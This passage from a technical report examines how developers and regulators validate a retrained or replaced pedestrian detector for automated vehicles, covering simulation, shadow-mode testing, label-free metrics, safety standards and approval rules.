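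Few studies connect these levels. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of the 235 studies reported more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor data and driving behaviour, and that even these do not establish which differences change a test's verdict. A developer can check this for a particular replacement by recreating in simulation real encounters where the old and new models disagreed. If the new model lost 25 pedestrians at night on the road but loses only 12 of them in simulation, the simulator fails to reproduce about half of that regression.

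Some situations have no real recording for comparison. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents a generative simulator that responds to driving commands, so engineers can test what would have happened if the car had not yielded. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, it produces camera and lidar data, including for scenes that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) also shows real scenes converted into purely synthetic ones with different weather or times of day. These tools can reveal failures worth investigating, but a pass is weaker evidence because, without a real recording, nobody can measure how closely the generated lidar data match real reflections.

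### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests its complete driving software in simulation. The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light, and that require urgent braking or steering. Waymo tests sensor failures separately.

To choose scenarios, engineers combine types of road user, positions, manoeuvres, traffic controls and road features. They remove combinations that are outside the ODD or cannot lead to a conflict, then check the rest against crash databases, recordings of human drivers' near-crashes and Waymo's driving data. When Waymo prepared to expand from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Engineers added scenes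 such as a person breaking out of a crowd or jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

They build most scenarios from sensor data recorded on a test track, and can then change the speed or position of other road users to make the conflict more urgent. For scenes that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, they generate all the sensor data. The simulation runs the same perception, prediction and planning software as the car. It also delays each part by the 95th percentile of its computing time in real vehicles, so if a new detector were slower, its computing time would have to be measured again.

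Waymo compares the candidate software with a model of a human driver called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict). The model's response time comes from data on attentive human drivers and is longer when a danger develops gradually. Waymo simulates NIEON braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best result, an advantage that no human driver has. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, using NIEON as the responding driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. Waymo gives NIEON a faster response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the comparison stricter.

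Waymo also uses NIEON to select scenarios. Conflicts that every driver or no driver could avoid do not help distinguish good software from bad. Engineers therefore run NIEON with several response times and add scenarios to any group in which NIEON's collision rate does not change significantly with response time.

Each simulated run produces two results:

- **Collisions** include any contact, except when the Waymo car is stationary or another road user hits only its rear.
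- **Serious injury events** are collisions in which the estimated probability of a serious injury reaches a threshold. The threshold is 5% for crashes between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The software must do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, as well as in all conflicts with vehicles combined and all those with pedestrians and cyclists combined. The separate requirement for each group prevents good results in one from hiding poor results in another. Waymo uses the outcome as one of several inputs when deciding whether to release the software.

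The software passed the evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix, which contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. Kusano and colleagues do not publish collision counts for the software or NIEON, so readers cannot tell by how much the software passed. The evaluation also does not weight scenarios by how often they occur, so its results do not give a crash rate.

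Waymo checked the coverage of the scenario collection against 419 simulated collisions from road tests in which an operator had taken over. The collection lacked 106 of them, or 25%, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Engineers added the missing types. Because the collection had these gaps despite being built from years of data, there is a strong reason to continue road testing alongside simulation.

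### Comparing releases, and simulation with the track

Engineers can compare releases on Waymo's fixed set of scenarios, but the same software does not always produce the same result. When Waymo repeated the evaluation about ten times, the 95th percentile of the change within groups of scenarios was 1.5% of scenarios for collisions and 0.6% for serious injuries. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so a difference of five or six collisions between two releases may be due to chance.

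A real difference can also be hard to interpret, as an example from Kusano and colleagues shows. One new release had more collisions than its predecessor in a group of scenes with pedestrians crossing. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder, which led to more contacts in simulation. Compared with NIEON, the increase was only one collision, because the change in driving also affected when NIEON began to react. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes. Because the benchmark can change with the candidate, developers should also compare the two releases directly.

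Before starting driverless service in a new area, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. The car drives itself towards soft pedestrian and cyclist mannequins, with a specialist behind the wheel. The simulation passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator gives a cautious estimate of collisions.

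This supports the simulator for the scenes tested, but a total can hide errors in both directions, so a simulator that misses one real collision and produces two false ones would pass. Soft mannequins also cannot represent crashes between vehicles, which account for 52% of the scenarios. A replacement detector might respond differently to the simulated images, so a good match with the old software does not guarantee that the simulator will be accurate for the replacement.

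Track tests include physical effects that software simulation can miss, such as communication delays and hardware faults. Song and colleagues report that preparing a car with cameras, positioning equipment and access to its internal signals can take considerable work. The small number of runs also limits what track tests can show. If the new model loses 2.5% of pedestrians at night, 20 independent runs would show no such failure about 60% of the time. Repeated runs with one mannequin on one track provide even less information, because clothing, background and lighting hardly change.

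### Silent running on the road

Silent running exposes a new model to the variety of ordinary traffic without letting it control the vehicle. Tesla calls this shadow mode. In a letter quoted by the trade publication Automotive Testing Technology International, the company says it runs new features in the background of customers' cars and compares their output with that of its existing Autopilot system and with what drivers do. It puts the fleet at hundreds of thousands of cars.

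For a new detector, the procedure could have four steps.

1. Both models process the same live frames, but only the old model's output reaches the tracker and the brakes.
2. Software in the car matches the boxes and looks for disagreements that last, for example, at least five of ten frames.
3. The car saves several seconds of sensor data around each disagreement and sends them to the developer.
4. People label the recording without knowing which model reported what. The developer then counts the case as a negative or positive flip.

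The second step keeps the amount of data manageable. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive an hour a day and capture ten frames a second produces 36 million frames daily. If the models disagree in 1% of them, that is 360,000 frames, many of them flagged only because one model's bounding box appeared a frame later than the other's.

Disagreement between two models can be a good sign that a driving situation is difficult. *Arguing Machines* (2019) compared steering by Tesla's Autopilot with steering by a separate neural network. Their disagreements predicted 90.4% of Autopilot disengagements in situations that people had rated as tricky. This result concerns steering, and a developer of detectors also needs to know how many disagreements are harmless.

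Live operation can also reveal timing problems. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software updates for embodied agents, such as robots, first in isolation and then in shadow mode. Some updates that had passed the isolated tests retried actions more often under live timing. Similarly, running two detection networks at once can overload the car's computer and delay the old model, so the developer has to reserve enough computing capacity for both.

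Errors that both models make produce no disagreement. In the example with 10,000 pedestrian encounters, silent running could find all 100 cases in which only one model detected the pedestrian. After labelling them, the developer would know that the new model misses 20 fewer people than the old one. The 440 people whom both models miss would not appear in the data, so the developer would not know that the new model misses 480 in total. Shared errors are especially likely if both models start from the same pretrained weights, or if the developer trained the new one to imitate the old.

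Other signals can expose some of these errors. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists several reasons for a car to save data, including objects that do not match between two cameras and a detection that suddenly disappears. Hard braking by the driver when neither model reports anything is another useful signal. The developer also needs labels for randomly chosen periods of driving, not just randomly chosen detections, because a pedestrian whom both models miss does not appear among the detections.

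Silent running has the same basic limit as replay. In the night encounter, the old model would trigger braking at 40 m, so the new model would receive images of the pedestrian from a car that was already slowing down.

### Comparing detectors without labels

Labelling takes time, and without labels a disagreement between models does not show which one was right. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing detectors by how stable their boxes are across nine versions of each image, made with small changes in brightness, contrast, colour, noise or sharpness. None of these changes moves an object, so a good detector should put its boxes in the same places every time.

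For each pair of versions, the method matches the boxes one to one, discards any match with an overlap (IoU) of 0.5 or less, and averages the remaining IoUs. The Cumulative Consensus Score (CCS) is the mean over all pairs. In an example with three versions, the first and second have two matching boxes, with IoUs of 0.56 and 0.60, which average 0.58. The second and third have one, with an IoU of 0.59. The only overlap between the first and third is 0.47, so that pair scores zero. The CCS is (0.58 + 0.59 + 0) / 3, or 0.39.

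Manoharan and colleagues tested whether CCS and three metrics that use labels rate the same detector best. F1 combines precision and recall, OC-cost measures how much correction the boxes need, and pPDQ also includes confidence in the correct class. The table shows how often CCS agreed with each metric on 1,000 street images, and how many images counted.

| Detectors compared | F1 | OC-cost | pPDQ |
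|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet | 95% of 130 | 89% of 234 | 76% of 140 |
| RetinaNet, before and after retraining with more data | 89% of 128 | 91% of 220 | 71% of 145 |
| Faster R-CNN, briefly and fully trained | 73% of 217 | 77% of 260 | 62% of 228 |

The paper's abstract reports agreement of over 90%, but only two of these nine results are that high. The method also leaves out most images, because it counts only those on which both CCS and the labelled metric show a clear difference. For the first pair of detectors, a looser CCS threshold reduced agreement with F1 to 75%, while a stricter one raised it to 100% on far fewer images. Setting this threshold requires labelled images, so a developer cannot apply the full procedure without labels.

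CCS still did much better than simpler signals. Average confidence, the stability of the number of boxes and a basic overlap measure agreed with F1 in only 46–56% of cases, which is close to chance.

Its main weakness is that a detector can be consistently wrong. Manoharan and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one object, in which the detector is right on each version with probability p. The expected score is the probability that two versions give the same result:

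p² + (1 − p)²

A detector that is right 90% of the time scores 0.82, and so does one that is right 10% of the time. The formula ranks two detectors correctly only if their accuracies add up to more than 100%. For example, a detector that is right 40% of the time scores 0.52, which is lower than the 0.82 for the detector that is right 10% of the time.

The actual method avoids part of this problem by giving zero to a pair of versions in which the detector reports nothing. But this rule also gives 0 to a detector that correctly reports nothing on an empty street, while one that always mistakes the same poster for a pedestrian scores 1. The score can also hide missed people. If an image contains two pedestrians, a detector that always finds the first, with an identical box, and never finds the second scores 1. A detector that finds both every time, but whose boxes shift slightly and overlap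 by 0.8, scores only 0.8.

Processing the nine versions took a median of 265 ms per image on a data-centre graphics card, which is too slow to do for every frame in a car. A developer could instead calculate CCS for recordings from silent running and label those with unstable detections first. Recordings with stable errors would then be labelled last, so the developer also has to label some recordings chosen at random.

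## What engineering standards ask when a model changes

Engineering standards set out what evidence a developer has to produce for a new model, who reviews it and what happens to the safety case. They are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding. Carmakers often write them into contracts with suppliers, and regulators may refer to them when deciding on legal approval.

### Faults, weak performance and AI elements

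Developers of road vehicles use three standards together.

| Standard | What it covers | Example in a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software | a memory error changes a weight while the car is moving |
| ISO 21448 | hazards that arise without a fault, because performance or the specification is inadequate | the network runs as designed but misses people in dark clothing |
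| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | both kinds of problem in AI elements | the training data contained too few people at night |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends the other two standards. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the AI system around it, but components that contain no AI model stay under ISO 26262, even if they are part of the AI system. If a retrained detector needs larger images, for example, engineers change the network under ISO/PAS 8800 and the program that resizes the images under ISO 26262.

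Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver can prevent an accident. The result is a safety integrity level from A to D, or "quality management" (QM) for hazards that need only ordinary quality control. The rating depends on what the vehicle does, so retraining a network does not normally change it.

A network with a QM rating can still cause harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for hands-off driving on motorways whose perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway itself and offers the driver hands-off mode. The possible injuries are severe, but the situation is rare and drivers can normally control it, so ISO 26262 gives a QM rating. ISO 21448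 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because people could be hurt and drivers will not always react in time. A developer who looked only at the QM rating might replace this network without any safety analysis.

ISO 21448 allows several criteria for acceptable risk. One of them, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be "globally at least as good" as the existing one. A global comparison can hide a regression, although the criterion seems well suited to replacements. In the example with 10,000 pedestrian encounters, the new model would pass because it misses 20 fewer people overall, even though it misses 15 more at night. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how developers break the global criterion down into measurable targets for each class of scenario. A separate target for pedestrians at night could expose the regression.

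### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires after retraining

Under ISO 26262, a change starts with an impact analysis. Engineers identify the requirements, components and tests that the change affects, then repeat the affected work. Retraining a network may change its output for any image, so the analysis cannot narrow the work down much.

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800, on measures during operation, deals with changes after release. Subclause 14.8.3 covers retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the standard requires re-approval of any modified AI system before it returns to operation. This approval is part of the developer's safety process and does not replace a regulator's decision.

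The standard's other requirements show what a retrained detector involves:

1. **Field risk.** The developer collects data from vehicles in service, evaluates the risk and chooses a countermeasure. Retraining is one option, and restricting the ODD is another.
2. **Data.** Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, explain that developers must be able to update the requirements for a dataset when the AI system, the surrounding system or the range of inputs changes. New night images therefore need written requirements, each linked to a safety requirement for the detector.
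3. **Verification.** Hawkins lists the rules for testing. Developers test AI components alone where possible and then test the integrated AI system. Every component test needs a pass or fail criterion, and the tests have to cover the specified range of inputs.
4. **Target hardware.** Developers identify differences between the computers used for development and the one in the vehicle, and assess whether these could affect safety.
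5. **Validation.** Developers confirm that the AI system meets its safety requirements inside the complete vehicle system.

If the new model meets its requirements only in some conditions, the developer has to report this to the team responsible for the whole system. That team might then exclude unlit roads from the ODD, for example.

None of the requirements Hawkins lists calls for comparing the new model with the old one case by case, so a developer who wants to control negative flips has to add their own requirement.

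### When the argument expires without a new model

Subclause 14.5 requires continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, the part of the safety case that covers the AI system. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a software vendor's guide to the standard, lists the purposes as assessing remaining uncertainties, revealing unexpected behaviour and detecting ODD changes early.

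*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how a safety argument can fail while the network stays the same. A classifier is right 87% of the time, and the safety case assumes that the vehicle meets the relevant kind of object once every ten hours. That gives one error about every 77 hours. If the object becomes twice as common, the risk doubles to one error about every 38 hours, even though the classifier's accuracy has not changed.

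### A simple monitor can reduce the work

Some system designs need less new evidence after retraining. Skoglund and colleagues describe a network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge, paired with a simpler monitor. If voltage or temperature indicates danger, the monitor blocks the network's output, which prevents the battery from overheating. Developers can place the strictest safety requirements on the monitor and verify it by conventional methods. When they retrain the network, most of the evidence for the monitor remains valid.

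Unless the monitor catches every dangerous failure of the network, the network must still meet some of the safety requirements, as Skoglund and colleagues point out. A simple monitor such as a thermometer can reveal an overheating battery. The design is less useful for perception, because no simple component can reliably tell whether a camera image contains a pedestrian.

### Transfer learning and development tools

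Annex G of ISO/PAS 8800 gives examples of design and development measures for AI systems. It is informative, so a company can claim conformity with the standard without following it. In the August 2024 draft from ISO, the annex lists transfer learning, the reuse of a network trained for another task, among "training safety measures". It also has entries for modifying AI models and for analysing differences connected with the target hardware.

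Pretrained weights can make a detector more robust, but they can also carry faults into it. A developer therefore needs test results for the finished detector before counting a pretrained model as a safety measure.

Clause 15 concerns confidence in the software used to build and evaluate a model, including AI development frameworks, such as training libraries, and other tools that support the safety life cycle. This software can affect a release decision even if the network does not change, because two evaluation programs can give the same weights different scores, as in the grape disease study. A developer who updates the evaluation program between two releases should therefore score both models again with the new version.

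Ansys describes clause 15 as covering tools that themselves use AI, but the official scope, which the Serbian standards institute ISS reproduces, says that the document gives no specific guidelines for such tools. Developers who use a network to label night images therefore have little guidance, even though the network's errors can pass into the detector. Ansys expects a later standard, ISO 22440, to consolidate the clause.

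ISS lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision and records that a proposal for a second part ended in March 2026.

### AMLAS and partial reassessment

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine learning component. It has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and includes an argument pattern for using that evidence in the safety case. AMLAS is not a standard, but Picardi and colleagues say developers can use it to show compliance with standards.

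*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for focusing mainly on development. Picardi and colleagues, who include some of AMLAS's creators, write that current practice requires developers to repeat the whole AMLAS process and write a new safety case after retraining, because even a small change in the data can have unpredictable effects. They propose "transfer assurance" to make the work more proportionate to the change.

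The process begins before the first release, when developers turn the assumptions in the safety case into monitors. For example, if a safety case assumes that false detections of speed limit signs are rare, the car can use its position to count detections of 30 mph signs on a motorway, which are almost certainly false.

When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, experts use their judgement rather than an automatic calculation to assess which parts of the safety case the change affects. They may decide to restrict operation instead of changing the model. If retraining is necessary, developers keep as much of the network fixed as they can and repeat only the affected AMLAS activities.

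Developers would have to justify how they collected and labelled the new night images. They could reuse the evidence about the quality of the old daytime images, but not the old test results, even if they froze most of the network, because a retrained detection head can change the output on daytime images too.

Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out a strategy for partly reassessing a model that developers train in steps. Guidance is also missing on when to gather data, relabel existing images or restrict what the safety case covers. Cheng and Yan's layer-by-layer proofs are one technical way to reuse evidence about a partly frozen network, but they do not yet work for full-size detectors.

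### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard, first published in 2020, for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole product and lists topics the case must address, including machine learning. An independent assessor reviews the case. The standard sets no numerical limit on accidents or detection errors.

When a model changes, the developer has to revise the safety case. For a retrained detector, that means finding every claim that relies on the old network's results and supplying new evidence. The change can also affect claims about other components. For example, if the tracker's settings depend on how long the old network typically lost a pedestrian, the claims about the tracker need review.

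UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes them as a known way to monitor whether claims remain valid. One indicator might count how often the detector loses a nearby pedestrian for more than half a second. A developer who replaces the model can keep the same indicator but needs to measure it again with the new model.

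### Aviation

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, relies on tracing requirements to the code that implements them. A neural network has no lines of code for "detect a person on the runway", so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed non-binding guidance on what it calls learning assurance. The first guidance paper, in 2021, covered systems that assist people, and the second, in 2024, added systems that work with people as a team. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning the guidance into detailed specifications with accepted ways to comply.

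The European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning. It was still a draft at the end of 2025.

Both documents cover only models that finish learning before they enter service, so developers retrain a network on the ground and treat the result as a new version. Under EASA's guidance, they check that the new data are complete and representative, then verify the trained network. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because conversion can change its output, for example by rounding the weights.

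EASA expects an impact assessment for a model that someone else trained. The applicant compares the model's intended behaviour, operating conditions and performance with what the new use requires, and checks whether the documentation is adequate. With an off-the-shelf model, the applicant also looks for functions the aircraft does not need and prepares to deactivate them. The documentation requirement may be hard to meet for a public backbone, because its publisher often does not disclose all the training images.

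### Rail

European railway engineers use EN 50126 for the system life cycle, EN 50128 (which EN 50716 replaced in 2023) for software, and EN 50129 for the safety cases of electronic signalling systems. These standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. SIL 3 corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours.

The software rules are written for code that engineers develop from a specification, so they do not cover how to verify a trained network. Peleska and colleagues, whose freight train design appeared earlier, fill this gap with two standards from outside the railway, UL 4600 and ISO 21448. They argue that an unstaffed freight train could be certified today under these standards together with EN 50128 and EN 50129. Statistical tests estimate each network's error probability, and redundant channels lower the whole system's calculated hazard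 rate enough to meet SIL 3.

After retraining one network, developers would have to repeat its statistical tests, recalculate the hazard rate and check that the channels still fail independently. EN 50129 also separates the safety case for a product from the case for its use at a particular site. A change to the detector can therefore affect the safety case for every line where it runs.

### One change under each regime

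Suppose a developer retrains a detector with several thousand new night images but keeps the network design, camera and ODD the same. The table compares the main work for a car with the work for equivalent systems in aircraft and trains.

| Regime | Main work after retraining |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | analyse the impact of the change and repeat the affected software and integration tests |
| ISO 21448 | reassess hazards from missed and false detections, and validate against the accepted risk |
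| ISO/PAS 8800 | update data requirements, test the new model alone and in the system, revise the argument and re-approve |
| UL 4600 | revise all affected claims and have an independent assessor review them |
| AMLAS | repeat all six stages and write a new safety case |
| EASA guidance and draft ED-324/ARP6983 | verify the new data and the trained network, then verify it again on the aircraft's computer |
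| Railway standards with UL 4600 and ISO 21448 | repeat the statistical tests, recalculate the system's hazard rate and revise the safety cases |

The testing is similar across all the regimes in the table, so a developer who follows several can use one set of results but has to present them differently for each.

The scope of the work depends heavily on the impact analysis. A team that describes the change as "better detection at night" may plan only night tests, but it should treat every detection result as affected until tests show otherwise. The definition of the driving task, the vehicle's braking data and the recorded scenarios can remain as they are.

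### Process without thresholds

Critics often say that these documents prescribe a process but leave the developer to set the numbers. ISO acknowledges in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company that sells help with the standard, says that this deliberate freedom makes the document much harder to interpret and apply.

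ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already derived the AI component's error rates from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that existing standards do not show how to do this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions and a person takes over on request. Developers therefore have to work out these error rates, the most difficult numbers to set, without much guidance.

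The example requirements that Abbaspour and colleagues give for the hands-off system show how easily requirements can conflict. The software must decide correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is inside its ODD, and it may make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a decision, the 99% requirement allows at least 1,800 errors in ten hours, while the other limit allows one. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list only as a proof of concept, but a real developer could make the same mistake while following every step of the process.

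The main reply is that no single threshold would suit every vehicle. For example, detecting stop signs at 80 m is enough in towns but not on fast rural roads.

A strict numerical requirement may also be impossible to verify. Mickle and Nelson give the example of requiring that a detector miss a nearby pedestrian in two consecutive frames less than once in a million hours. Showing this directly at 95% confidence would take about three million hours without such an event, or more than three years for 100 cars driving day and night. Repeating that after each retraining is unrealistic. Their example therefore combines a numerical test with evidence that the data include sufficiently different types of pedestrians.

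The reply justifies leaving the numbers open, but standards could still do more to control how developers choose them. A standard could require developers to fix their limits before testing and to show how each one follows from the acceptable risk for the vehicle. It could also require them to run the old and new models on the same encounters and report the negative flips in each slice. An assessor could then see the loss at night in the pedestrian example, even if the new model met its overall limit.

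## When a changed model needs a regulator's approval

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the company re-approves a changed model internally. Whether a regulator must also approve it depends on the product and the country. There are three main legal arrangements.

| Arrangement | Example | What happens when the developer replaces the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | cars in the EU | the manufacturer judges whether the change affects the approval and, if it does, applies to extend it |
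| Approval of a plan | medical devices in the US | the manufacturer can make the changes the plan describes, if they pass the plan's tests |
| Self-certification and recall | cars in the US | the manufacturer releases the model without asking, and must repair it free of charge if it has a safety defect |

### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

Under type approval, an authority examines a representative vehicle and its documents, and the manufacturer can then sell more vehicles of the same type. A later software update can make those vehicles differ from the one the authority examined. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), addresses this problem. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation has applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types in the EU whose manufacturers use updates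 to change approved characteristics after registration.

The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions. A network's weights are digital data, so replacing them is a software update even if no code changes.

The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update procedures as well as an approval for the vehicle type. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check the procedures at any time and withdraw it. For each update, UNECE requires the manufacturer to assess and record whether it

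- changes any parameter that defines an approved system or that the authority used to approve it
- adds, changes or enables functions compared with the approved vehicle
- affects any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation.

When an update changes a function, the manufacturer considers whether entries in the approval file need changing, whether the test results still cover the vehicle, and whether the change affects the type approval. It also has to identify other systems that depend on the updated one. For a detector, these would include the tracker and the braking controller. The record must confirm that the update passed verification and validation.

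The manufacturer therefore makes the first judgement, and the authority mainly checks how the manufacturer makes it. India has a similar standard, AIS-190. According to the *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024) from ICAT, an Indian vehicle testing centre, a manufacturer can release an update that does not affect any approved system, such as a bug fix, without contacting the authority. If the update does affect one, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval.

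### Whether a retrained detector affects the approval

A developer might retrain a car's pedestrian detector on new night images after the car's automatic braking has passed its approval tests with a pedestrian mannequin. On a strict reading, the old test results no longer cover the car because they came from a different network, but on a looser reading they still do as long as the car would pass again. The manufacturer can check this by repeating the tests itself.

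Under the strict reading, almost every retrained detector would need the authority's approval. The looser reading allows a release based on a few track runs, which can easily miss a regression. Review by the authority would not help much if its staff only repeated those runs.

The regulation also uses a software identification number for each approved system, the RXSWIN. The manufacturer must change this number only when an update leads to an extension of the existing approval or a new one. Two cars with different detectors can therefore carry the same number. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the manufacturer's register, which must list the software versions covered by each number and data for checking their integrity, such as hashes.

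If a wireless update requires skilled work on the car, such as recalibrating a sensor, the manufacturer must ensure that the update takes place only with a competent person present or in control.

### Automated lane keeping under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without further commands from the driver. It limits their use to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. According to *UN R157* (2022) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

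Some of its requirements concern perception directly. The original version required the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the system could detect other vehicles, with a minimum of 46 m. If a new network reduced the detection range from the declared 60 m to 50 m, the car would still meet the limit, but the approval file would be wrong, so the change would be relevant to approval under Regulation 156. A drop in recall at 40 m could be more dangerous, yet it might not alter any declared value.

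When a manufacturer reports a relevant change, the authority that granted the approval decides whether to extend it or require a new one. In September 2026, a UN working group supported a proposal on how manufacturers show that their safety management still complies. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the proposal would apply when an authority extends an existing approval, so a manufacturer applying for approval of a new model could also have to meet newer safety management rules.

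### Fully automated vehicles in the EU

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. It allows three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria and shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, and the authority assesses the evidence. Software updates follow UN Regulation No. 156.

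A new detector is much harder to treat as irrelevant to the approval here, because the approval file describes how the vehicle detects and responds to objects, the validation results and their uncertainty. The new detector needs new validation, which changes these entries. A more extensive replacement may even create a new vehicle type, because vehicles of the same type must not differ in essential aspects of their driving systems' characteristics and design. A vehicle whose network is retrained with the same design probably stays within the type, but one with both a new sensor and a new network may not.

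The regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that neither this regulation nor UN Regulation 157 defines risk itself. Regulation 157 also compares the vehicle with a human driver, specifically a competent and careful one. Neither benchmark is the old model, so a new detector could miss more pedestrians at night than its predecessor and still meet both.

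Until 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for the removal of this limit, but only for automated valet parking, for which it adds specific tests. Manufacturers specify the smallest road user that the system can detect and respond to, and testers place an object of that size in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The car must stop before reaching the object and continue once the path is clear. These tests would be easy to repeat with a new detector, and having to specify a larger minimum size for that detector would clearly change the approval.

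### The new UN regulation on automated driving

A broader UN regulation, provisionally numbered 185, would cover automated driving systems in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. UNECE adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or decline to apply it.

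According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer replacing a detector would then mainly have to revise the safety case, much as under UL 4600. This approach can account for weaknesses that no standard track test covers, but it depends more on the authority having experts who can find gaps in the manufacturer's argument.

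### Approving a plan for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical image detectors before sale through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A later change needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. As with vehicle updates, the manufacturer makes this judgement first. The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret words such as "major" and "significant" differently.

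In December 2022, Congress added another option, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews them together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. The FDA finalised its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance divides the plan into three parts, which the table applies to an imaginary detector of nodules in lung scans.

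| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | each planned change, in specific terms | retrain the network to work with scanners from two more manufacturers |
| Modification protocol | how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release | test on 1,000 new scans, and require that sensitivity falls by no more than 1 percentage point for any scanner or nodule size |
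| Impact assessment | benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together, and how the protocol limits the risks | more scanners supported, but a risk of missing small nodules, which the protocol tests separately |

A plan can cover improvements in performance, new types of input and some changes to how the device is used, as long as its intended use stays the same. The lung detector's plan could not include detecting bone fractures. If a retrained version fails a test in the protocol, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The ordinary rules apply to changes outside the plan, and changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

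The example protocol works only if its tests can detect small changes in performance. If 100 of the 1,000 scans contain small nodules, a single extra miss lowers measured sensitivity in that group by one percentage point. The manufacturer could not reliably show compliance with the limit, for the same reason that 1,000 night encounters were too few for the pedestrian detector. Because the agency will not see the results before release, a reviewer has to check a plan's sample sizes as carefully as its thresholds before approving it.

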